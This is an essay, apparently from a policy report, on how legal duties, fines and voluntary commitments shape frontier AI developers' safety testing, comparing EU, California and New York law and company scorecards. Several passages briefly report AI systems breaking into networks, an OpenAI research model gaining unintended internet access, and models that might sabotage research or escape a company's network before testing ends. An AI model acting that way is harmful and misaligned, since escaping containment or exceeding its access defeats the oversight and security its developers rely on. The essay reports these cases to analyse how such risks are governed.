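The usual defence of these tests is that they find real dangers even though they can't prove safety. Zero Energy supports this, because one successful run shows that a model can break into that network, while no practical number of failed runs could show that it never will. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack.

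Developers can also act on uncertain results. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said preliminary test results were strong enough that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in its safety framework. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter cyber safeguards after AISI tested the model, though OpenAI might have added them anyway. The UK government (2025) credits AISI more generally with helping companies find and fix weaknesses before their systems are widely used.

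Tests also leave a record if somebody writes down the conditions as well as the score. Because AISI recorded that Sol had failed on the same network, outsiders can see how large the improvement was. Buscemi and colleagues built their software partly to keep such records. It is designed to keep logs that reveal tampering and to put results from different tools into a common format. An early trial contributed to an official report on a company's product. If Finch were later found to discriminate, such a record would show what Rowan had measured and whether it had reason to look further.

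If a model breaks into a hardened network during testing, a regulator can reasonably demand stronger safeguards or a delay. A failed attempt is much weaker grounds for allowing release, unless the testers had enough time, computing power and access that a capable model would probably have succeeded.

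## How a legal duty changes a developer's incentives

A thorough assessment takes staff time and computing power, and it may reveal a fault that delays the launch. Developers have some commercial reasons to do one anyway, and a legal duty adds others, the simplest of which is fear of a fine.

### Fines and other losses

A company guided only by cost will carry out an assessment if:

C < p × F + L

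- C is the cost of the assessment, including any sales lost through delay.
- p is the probability that the authorities catch the company skipping the assessment and penalise it.
- F is the fine.
- L is the other losses the company expects if it skips the assessment, such as losing contracts, its reputation or access to a market. It already allows for how likely these losses are.

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's frontier AI law, allows up to $1 million per violation. From 1 January 2027, New York will allow the same for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. For a developer with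 $20 billion in turnover and a p of 5%, the figures are:

| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU | $600 million | $30 million |
| California | $1 million | $50,000 |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | $150,000 |

Suppose the assessment costs this developer $10 million. The EU's maximum fine would justify it if p were above about 1.7%. In California, a $1 million fine would cost less than the assessment even if the developer were certain to be fined. The developer could owe several fines if it broke several rules, but at a p of 5% it would take 200 violations for the expected fines to reach $10 million. So a fine this small can influence a large developer only if breaking the law also brings other losses, or if its managers think they ought to obey the law.

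The EU figure is a maximum, and actual fines may be much lower. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider the breach's seriousness and duration. It also takes into account any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice. If the Commission typically imposed a tenth of the maximum, the expected fine would be $3 million, which is less than the assessment costs.

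The €15 million maximum applies to companies with less than €500 million in turnover, so a start-up with sales of €50 million could owe 30% of a year's sales. For large companies that breach the EU's duties on high-risk systems, the maximum is also 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*. California requires all developers of frontier models to publish a report on each new model, but its penalties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million.

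American legislators considered much larger fines. California's maximum was originally $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) gives New York's original maximums as $10 million and $30 million. An earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed, would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $500 million of computing, the first fine could have reached $50 million.

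The other losses can be larger than any fine. If the developer earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, a three-month ban there would cost it about $1 billion in sales. Even a 1% chance of such a ban adds $10 million to L. Reputation is a less reliable incentive, because the public may blame a whole industry for one company's failure. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this problem. Where there is no legal duty to assess, as with frontier models in the UK, p × F is zero and the developer's incentive to assess comes only from L.

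### Rivals, false statements and safety staff

A law can also reduce what an assessment costs a developer. Suppose Alder spends $10 million on one and loses $30 million of business during the delay to a rival that skips its own, for a total cost of $40 million. If the law makes the rival wait too, the cost falls to $10 million, which may be acceptable to managers who wanted to test but feared losing customers. Alder could still gain by cheating while its rival waits, so the rule works only if both companies believe the authorities will enforce it. A rival whose model is below the compute threshold keeps its advantage.

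Law can also make false statements punishable. California bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage it. The law defines catastrophic risk as certain dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Suppose Alder wants to announce that outside experts have tested whether its new model can help people make biological weapons, when they only spent two days on an earlier version. Alder's lawyers would probably insist on changing the announcement. If customers can trust such statements more, a good safety record also becomes more valuable. The EU's fines for misleading information cover what a provider tells the Commission, not the public.

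The formula treats a company as a single decision-maker. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, contrast this view of companies as rational "black boxes" with regulation that targets their internal management. At Alder, the head of product may want to launch on Monday while the head of safety wants two more weeks of tests. The chief executive can waive the tests if they are only company policy, but if the law requires them, the head of safety can object that launching on Monday would be illegal.

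California gives such staff further protection. A frontier developer may not punish employees who work on severe risks for reporting a substantial danger to the authorities or to their managers. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send those reports to their directors at least every quarter, which makes a safety team's warning harder to ignore.

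### When a duty to assess is enough

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) studies laws that require companies to make their own plans for preventing harm. A regulator could instead prescribe a particular technology, but that is difficult if companies differ widely or their technology changes quickly. It could also set a limit on the harm itself, but that is difficult if it can't easily measure the harm. Frontier AI has both problems, which helps explain why the EU and California rely on companies' own safety frameworks.

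Coglianese and Lazer separate the decision to look for problems from the decision to act on the results. What the law has to enforce depends on whether each step is in the company's own interest. For Alder, the four possibilities might look like this:

| Does looking pay? | Does acting pay? | What the law must enforce | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | Checking whether Wren misquotes fees |
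| No | Yes | The assessment | Searching for rare faults that would expose customers' login details |
| Yes | No | Action on the results | Measuring cyber skills to improve a product, then restricting who can use them |
| No | No | Both | Testing for help with a pathogen, then adding safeguards |

Suppose Alder's assessment shows that a safeguard would cost Alder $15 million more than it would bring in. If Alder considers only cost, it will add the safeguard only if it expects to lose more than $15 million by leaving it out. A fine for skipping the assessment won't affect this decision, because Alder has already completed the assessment.

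A duty to plan can be enough if acting on the plan saves money. Massachusetts required companies that used large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but didn't require them to carry out their plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Using fewer chemicals can lower a company's costs, whereas protection against a pathogen mostly benefits people who will never be Alder's customers. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is one where the law has to enforce both planning and carrying out the plan.

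### Box-ticking and silence

A company may produce the required documents without looking hard for problems. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture ordered meat and poultry plants to analyse their hazards and plan how to control them. It reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01 and found significant violations in 44, mostly because the hazard analysis was incomplete. Its inspectors were in the plants continuously but could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. The AI Office could have a similar problem if it receives Alder's framework but has too few experts to tell whether Alder chose the right tests.

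Even so, *Salmonella* in the meat fell by about 10–60%, depending on the product. This before-and-after comparison suggests that a duty can be useful even when most companies comply badly, though Coglianese and Lazer caution that it doesn't rule out other causes.

A duty can also discourage companies from looking for problems or writing them down. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a company thinks a study has a 10% chance of finding a way to save $1 million, so it expects to gain $100,000, before the cost of the study. But if the study also has a 10% chance of revealing a problem that the regulator will make the company spend $2 million to fix, the company expects to lose $100,000 and would refuse to do the study even if it were free. If it has already done the study, it has a reason to hide the result.

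California's law could have this effect, because it penalises large developers that don't follow their own frameworks. Alder could protect itself by changing "we will test for 20 working days" to "we will test for an appropriate period". The law requires frameworks to cover ten topics and developers to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, but it sets no minimum for the tests.

Lawmakers can make it less risky for developers to report honestly. California, for example, exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments from public records requests, but this leaves outsiders with less to check.

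### Cooperation backed by a threat

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue that regulators should start with persuasion, move to tougher measures if a company doesn't cooperate, and ease off when it does, rather than always punishing companies or always trusting them. They picture these measures as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base because regulators use it most, and the harshest penalties at the top. A regulator should need the top penalties less often if they are more severe.

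The AI Office has most of such an enforcement pyramid, from informal discussions through demands for information to fines and the withdrawal of a model, while AISI has only the informal discussions at the base. Ayres and Braithwaite's theory suggests that companies cooperate more when refusing would lead to harsher measures, although defenders of the British approach think developers tell AISI more because it can't punish them.

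Ayres and Braithwaite also propose "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules, a public authority approves them, and the state enforces them if the company doesn't. California has adopted this idea without the approval step. Alder could therefore write weak rules, follow them and owe no penalty. Braithwaite adds in *Responsive regulation* that companies' money will corrupt regulation unless a third party is involved. For frontier models, the third party could be an independent evaluator or a campaign group, if it can see enough of the evidence.

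### The chemical industry's voluntary programme

The best-known test of self-regulation without penalties is Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry's trade association launched in 1989 after the Bhopal disaster and other accidents damaged public trust. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

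In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested two predictions about the programme. Members might improve faster than other companies through peer pressure, shared values and the exchange of good methods, or companies might join for the reputation and then make little effort. King and Lenox used emissions data from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry.

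Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme, and members improved no faster than non-members. In some calculations members improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The evidence that the programme did no visible good is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Members may also have appeared to pollute more partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

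Over the same period, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Anyone who looked only at members would have seen a large improvement and might have credited the programme. Researchers studying AI developers can easily make this mistake, because nearly all the leading companies have made similar commitments, leaving few others for comparison.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with self-regulation in the American nuclear industry, which an earlier study had judged highly successful. The nuclear industry had few companies and little competition, and a government regulator could shut down a plant. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and rely on pressure from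 campaigners or the threat of regulation.

### What each account predicts

Applied to AI developers, these accounts lead to different expectations:

| Account | Under voluntary commitments | Once the duty is law |
|---|---|---|
| Cost alone | Developers test when it pays, and cut back when a rival gets ahead | The biggest changes come where fines and other losses are largest |
| Management-based regulation | Developers mostly fix problems that are cheap or bad for business | Documents multiply, but safeguards improve mainly where officials can judge them |
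| Responsive regulation | Cooperation is best where the government could plausibly do something tougher | Developers cooperate more, even if fines are rare |
| Peer pressure and shared values | Companies that sign improve faster than others, especially the weakest | Developers that already met the standard change little |
| Joining for the good name | Weak performers sign too, and improve no faster than others | Behaviour changes once outsiders can check and punish it |

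All five accounts are compatible with developers publishing more documents, such as safety frameworks, after a law takes effect, so an increase in publication can't show which account is right. Better evidence would be a developer doing something expensive, such as delaying a launch or adding a safeguard that drives customers away. Timing could also help, because the EU's duties for new frontier models began in August 2025 but the Commission could not impose fines for another year. Developers that obey the law for its own sake should have changed by August 2025, while those that mainly fear fines had less reason to change until August 2026 approached.

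## What developers did under voluntary commitments

Frontier developers made several rounds of public promises before the EU's obligations for their models began to apply in August 2025. Most of the evidence on whether developers kept these promises comes from researchers who compared them with what the companies later published.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing their models for dangers, sharing information about risks, protecting their model weights from theft and rewarding outsiders who reported flaws. The White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept these commitments.

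*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, while Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, met four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies.

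Scores varied even more between promises:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Test for all the dangers the commitments list | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

The promises that every company kept took little effort. Companies advertise what their models can do anyway, and all 16 met the promise to join a forum by joining a consortium that the US government had set up. Protecting model weights takes more effort, and companies averaged 17% on that commitment, with 11 scoring zero.

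A score of zero doesn't prove that a company did nothing. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company that described its security in detail might help thieves. Some signatories also train few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect.

Vague wording made the scoring harder. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the scores, compared with about half expected by chance. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

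Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. Heavier polluters, by contrast, were more likely to join the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. In both cases, signatories' records partly reflect which companies chose to sign.

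### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

Twenty companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which came out of the Seoul summit of May 2024. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before release, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds.

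Only four companies had published a framework by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). In November 2025, nine months after the deadline, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 signatories still had none. The eight included the Chinese companies MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu (now Z.ai).

The number of published frameworks rose from four to twelve in a little over a year. This is probably the best evidence that a voluntary promise changed what developers did, although the increase had other possible causes. The AI Act became law in 2024, so companies knew that the EU would soon want similar documents. The promise also required little new work from the leading companies. As *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes, it drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted.

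The frameworks themselves are often weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them low scores. They accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field when it is compared with industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their more serious criticism is that many commitments are too vague for outsiders to predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept them. If Alder promised "appropriate" safeguards for a model that can break into networks, it could claim that almost any safeguard met the promise.

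Even when a company's promises are clear, outsiders need to see what happens inside the company to check whether it keeps them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) finds that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. According to the paper, Anthropic and G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, have promised to commission outside reviews.

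### Two newer scorecards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts gave grades in six areas, and the institute averaged them on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3. The index also records who signed the Seoul commitments, who published a framework and who let outsiders test a flagship model before release:

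| Company and model | Score | Signed Seoul | Framework published | Outside testers before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.66 | Yes | Yes | AISI |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 2.28 | Yes | Yes | AISI, its US counterpart and private organisations |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.01 | Yes | Yes | Private organisations |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 1.32 | Yes | Yes | Private organisations |
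| Z.ai, GLM-5 | 0.88 | Yes | No | None |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | 0.87 | No | No | None disclosed |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | 0.65 | Yes | Yes | None disclosed |
| DeepSeek, V4 | 0.47 | No | No | None disclosed |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | 0.33 | Yes | No | None disclosed |

Signing the Seoul commitments doesn't guarantee a good score. Z.ai and Mistral signed but haven't published a framework. xAI has published one, but the reviewers found that it doesn't connect crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

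Even the leaders did not provide some of the more demanding kinds of evidence. None of the nine companies disclosed an uplift trial for its flagship model or an independent review of its safety evaluations. Anthropic had run uplift trials for its previous model, Opus 4.6, but not for Opus 4.7.

The scores are subjective because each reviewer could weigh the indicators differently, and the institute could not verify what companies told it. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which is more a political position than a safety practice. Another is whether it answered the institute's own survey. Small differences between companies therefore mean little, but the gap between the top three and the bottom three is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

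*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures only how much developers publish about their models, the data and computing power behind them, and their effects. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), and the researchers prepared the other six. The average depends on which companies are in the sample, so the fall doesn't mean every developer became more secretive.

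IBM scored 95 on the transparency index but 53% on the White House commitments, so a company's rank depends heavily on what researchers measure. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index, which did well on the White House commitments, scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very good one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* similarly concludes from the wide spread of scores that transparency depends mainly on each company's priorities, not on industry-wide incentives.

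### Which developers gave AISI access

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers and a group of governments agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. The agreement had no penalty for refusing, and some developers still hadn't given AISI early access when MPs reported on this in May 2024.

AISI's access to models had improved by 2026, at least at two companies. It tested pre-release versions of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic let it read Opus 4.7's full reasoning, and OpenAI gave it prototypes of its safeguards and unpublished details of its monitoring. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed memorandums with the British government in 2025, which may have helped, but Anthropic had already let AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

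Google DeepMind and Meta named several private testers for their models, but not AISI. AISI may still have had access, because some government testing stays confidential. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators, including AISI and its US counterpart, prefer not to publish their full findings. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing before release.

Access can also be too short or come too late. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gave outside testers at most two to three weeks of continuous access, less than the 20 working days that the EU's code considers appropriate for most evaluations. OpenAI said that outside testing finished only after many of its own staff had begun using the model. If the model had been able to sabotage OpenAI's research or escape the company's network, the testers might have discovered this only after it had done damage. Meta's outside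 tests finished before the model was widely used inside the company.

### How companies changed their promises

Developers can change the safety frameworks they write for themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic published the third version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version replaced some binding promises, including one to pause if Anthropic's safeguards fell short, with recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic doesn't commit to following alone. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their promises to pause.

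These changes are hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which all four companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. The promise made no exception for what competitors do. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can still say it has never broken the promise.

There is a serious argument for making a pause depend on competitors. If Alder stops training a dangerous model and a less careful rival continues, the public may be no safer, and Alder loses its influence over how the technology develops. But if every developer reserves the right to match its least careful competitor, one company's lower standard can spread to all of them. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a coordinated slowdown, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. They would stop only if competitors in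 several countries, including China, agreed to verifiable terms. They haven't said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

Companies have also changed their promises about how customers may use their models. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta dropped earlier bans on military use.

Some revisions strengthened the frameworks. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) and risks from internal use. Meta described its threat scenarios in more detail. Both companies now examine more dangers but promise less about what they will do if they find one. Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have put a lasting alternative in place.

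### Restraint that no law required

Developers have sometimes limited access to a model when a wider release could have earned them more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and web browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance. Some runs cost less than $50. Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos. The first version it released to the general public, in June 2026, was Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards.

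Anthropic showed this restraint only months after weakening its promise to pause, so a company's written policy can be a poor guide to what it does. Limiting access also had commercial advantages. A developer that does so can still charge selected organisations, and it is less likely to face lawsuits or lose customers because its model helped criminals break into banks. The EU already required Anthropic to assess and reduce systemic risks, but no regulator had ordered it to limit access, and a less cautious company might have sold the model more widely.

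Anthropic also gave up a contract with the US Department of Defense rather than allow unrestricted use of its model. It was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The cost is easier to see in this case because the customer was ready to pay.

OpenAI paused some of its AI training twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI says it later resumed frontier training without live internet access. Pausing is expensive for a company competing with others, because it must still pay for researchers and computing capacity during a pause. But the September pause followed a containment failure, so it is stronger evidence that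 OpenAI will respond to an incident than that it will stop before one.

### Why the record can't show what a law would do

Companies differed widely in how far they kept their voluntary commitments, and some kinds of commitment were kept much more than others. To learn what a law would have changed, researchers would need to compare similar developers over the same period, some with a legal duty and some without. This is difficult because the leading developers sell the same models in many countries and usually run one set of tests for all of them, so a company that tests thoroughly for the EU will look equally careful in Britain.

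The newer scorecards also cover a period when some duties were already law. The EU's rules for new frontier models had applied for ten months when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence, and the institute links the fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the EU and the United States. The White House study is closer to a record of purely voluntary conduct because its evidence ends in December 2024, although companies could already see by then that regulation was coming.

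A better score under a law wouldn't necessarily mean safer conduct either. If the eleven companies that scored zero for protecting model weights had to publish a summary of their security, their scores would rise even if they only described locks and passwords they had used for years. A company that improved its security after a legal order but published nothing would still score zero.

Signing the EU's Code of Practice is also a poor guide to a developer's safety practices. Mistral signed the whole code and came last in the safety index, while Meta refused to sign and came fourth. Because the legal duties apply with or without a signature, this comparison is better evidence about the two companies than about the effect of the law.

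### New voluntary schemes in 2026

Governments still rely on voluntary arrangements. On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finished designing tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems, according to Rozen (2026), *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to discuss the tests. Under the president's order, officials ask companies for previews of powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

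The official did not say what the tests measure or how the government will report the results. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so researchers can't check whether companies follow it, as they could with the 2023 commitments. Tests of hacking ability would also miss a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

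American developers may not feel entirely free to refuse to share previews of their models. In June, within days of Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it, using export controls and citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. Neither order was part of the testing framework, but developers know that the government has a way to stop a release.

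The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting that President Macron hosted. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies among the signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the company Sakana AI. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reports that the declaration remains open to new signatories, which explains the extra countries but not Sakana AI's absence.

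The developers promised to:

- disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks
- support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"
- be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use

Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Both sides agreed to work towards common evaluation methods, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and share information about serious incidents.

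Two of these promises extend beyond the usual focus on release. A shutdown mechanism that works during training could help with accidents like those at OpenAI, and a standard format would make it easier to compare test results between companies. The testing promise is weaker because it also has to be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that gives testers three days with a model could argue that it already complies.

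The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. In the EU, this mostly repeats what the law already requires. The UK has no binding standards for frontier models, so the promise will add little there until the government adopts some.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the declaration is weak. It sets no common limit on risk, no minimum time for testing and no penalty for companies that break their commitments. It also sets no deadline for developers to publish anything. The Seoul commitments did, so researchers could identify the eight companies that missed it.

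## What changed when frontier safety duties became law

The Seoul commitments set a date for publishing safety frameworks, but no government could punish the companies that missed it. California gained that power over the largest developers when SB 53, its frontier AI law, took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's duties for new frontier models had begun five months earlier.

### What California requires

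California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *California SB 53* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's AI policy database, lists what the framework must describe, including the developer's approach to capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the theft of model weights. Developers choose the approach themselves. The California State Assembly noted in its analysis of an earlier draft that the bill prescribed no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

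If Alder were large enough to be covered, it would also have to publish a report whenever it released a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report would give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and summarise Alder's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Alder could put this information in a system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a new model. It could black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it would have to keep the full text for five years.

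Alder doesn't have to publish a report on a model that only its staff use, but it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in reports on internal models, because their published frameworks leave a record that others can hold against them. The paper also accepts that a developer could understate the risks if no outsider can check. The second point seems stronger for California's summaries, because they are confidential.

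Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

California does not set a safety standard that models must pass, and it does not approve models. If Alder's tests suggested that its model could help somebody make a pathogen, Alder would have to summarise that result and apply its own framework. It could then release the model if the framework allowed it.

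### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same core requirements and applies from 1 January 2027. CSIS identifies two notable differences: New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and its legislators removed whistleblower protections from an earlier version of the bill.

Illinois passed its law in mid-2026, building on California's and New York's laws and adding requirements, according to KPMG (2026). The most important addition is that developers must use outside evaluators. California and New York only ask developers to disclose whether they used them. Legislators in both states had included such a duty in earlier versions of their bills but removed it. CSIS attributes the removal in New York to fierce opposition.

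These differences may matter less than they seem to, because developers rarely want a separate safety process for each state. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to comply with the strictest common standard. If they do, Illinois's rules could affect how companies test models they sell everywhere.

### Which developers had a framework before the law

The most informative cases would be companies that published no safety framework until the law applied to them, but there don't seem to be any among the best-known developers. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version of the developers' frameworks and compares successive versions, commitment by commitment. Twelve developers had published a framework by the end of 2025, and the collection still covered twelve when it was released in September 2026.

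The table combines Zhu's counts, the Future of Life Institute's findings on Mistral and DeepSeek through June 2026, and the European Commission's list of signatories to its Code of Practice. "Weakened" includes commitments that a company removed or moved to another document.

| Developer | Framework before 2026 | New version in 2026 | Commitments added / strengthened / weakened | Signed EU code |
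|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 26 / 4 / 56 | In full |
| OpenAI | Yes | None by September | – | In full |
| Google | Yes | Yes | 11 / 10 / 6 | In full |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 57 / 13 / 11 | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | 8 / 4 / 9 | In full |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 10 / 10 / 24 | Safety chapter only |
| Mistral | No | None by June | – | In full |
| DeepSeek | No | None by June | – | No |

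Anthropic's figures are for version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A smaller revision followed, with five material changes.

California's compute and revenue thresholds may exclude both Mistral and DeepSeek, so they may not be the holdouts they appear to be. The EU's lower threshold is more likely to cover Mistral. But signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office, so Mistral could have written one that isn't public.

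xAI's timing fits the laws best. It published a draft in February 2025 and a final version ten days later, then revised it in August 2025, the month the EU's duties began, and again that December, just before California's. The December revision was also the only one in which xAI strengthened more commitments than it weakened. It contained only nine material changes, though, and in June 2026 xAI weakened 24 commitments.

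Release reports probably changed less than frameworks did. Under the White House commitments, developers already reported what their models could do, and California's law accepts the system cards they were publishing. The duty to state how far outsiders were involved in the assessment is newer. xAI disclosed no outside testers for Grok 4.1, but it released that model in November 2025, before the law took effect, so its reports on later models are a better test of the law.

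### More commitments, less precision

Companies added more to their frameworks after California's law took effect. Zhu found that they added 52 commitments in six revisions from before January 2026 and 121 in six from after it. Nearly half of the later additions came from Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's code but can't opt out of California's law. Meta also released a new flagship model in 2026, which gave it another reason to expand a thin framework.

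Companies also kept weakening their existing commitments. Of those they materially changed, they weakened 78% in the earlier revisions and 72% in the later ones. Some revisions removed a number that outsiders could have checked. For instance, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once included the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The revised text refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

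Zhu's figures are consistent with the concern that penalties push companies towards vaguer frameworks, but they don't show that the law had this effect, because companies weakened commitments at least as often before it. Six revisions before the law and six after are also too few to treat a fall from 78% to 72% as an improvement.

Developers also have to justify material changes to their frameworks. Zhu tested whether someone reading only the company's explanation would learn which commitments had changed and in which direction. The explanations failed to show this for 60% of material changes before 2026 and 67% afterwards. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened some promises in version 3.0, but readers of that explanation could not have identified 58 of the 86 material changes. A company can satisfy the duty to justify a revision without listing what it revised. Zhu proposes requiring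 a list of every material change, which a marked-up copy of the old text would provide automatically.

xAI's June 2026 revision raises a more basic problem. Zhu counted 44 material changes and found no explanation at all. If xAI published no justification anywhere, it seems to have broken California's law. A court might disagree, because the law doesn't define a "material modification" of a framework, and Zhu's definition applies to individual commitments.

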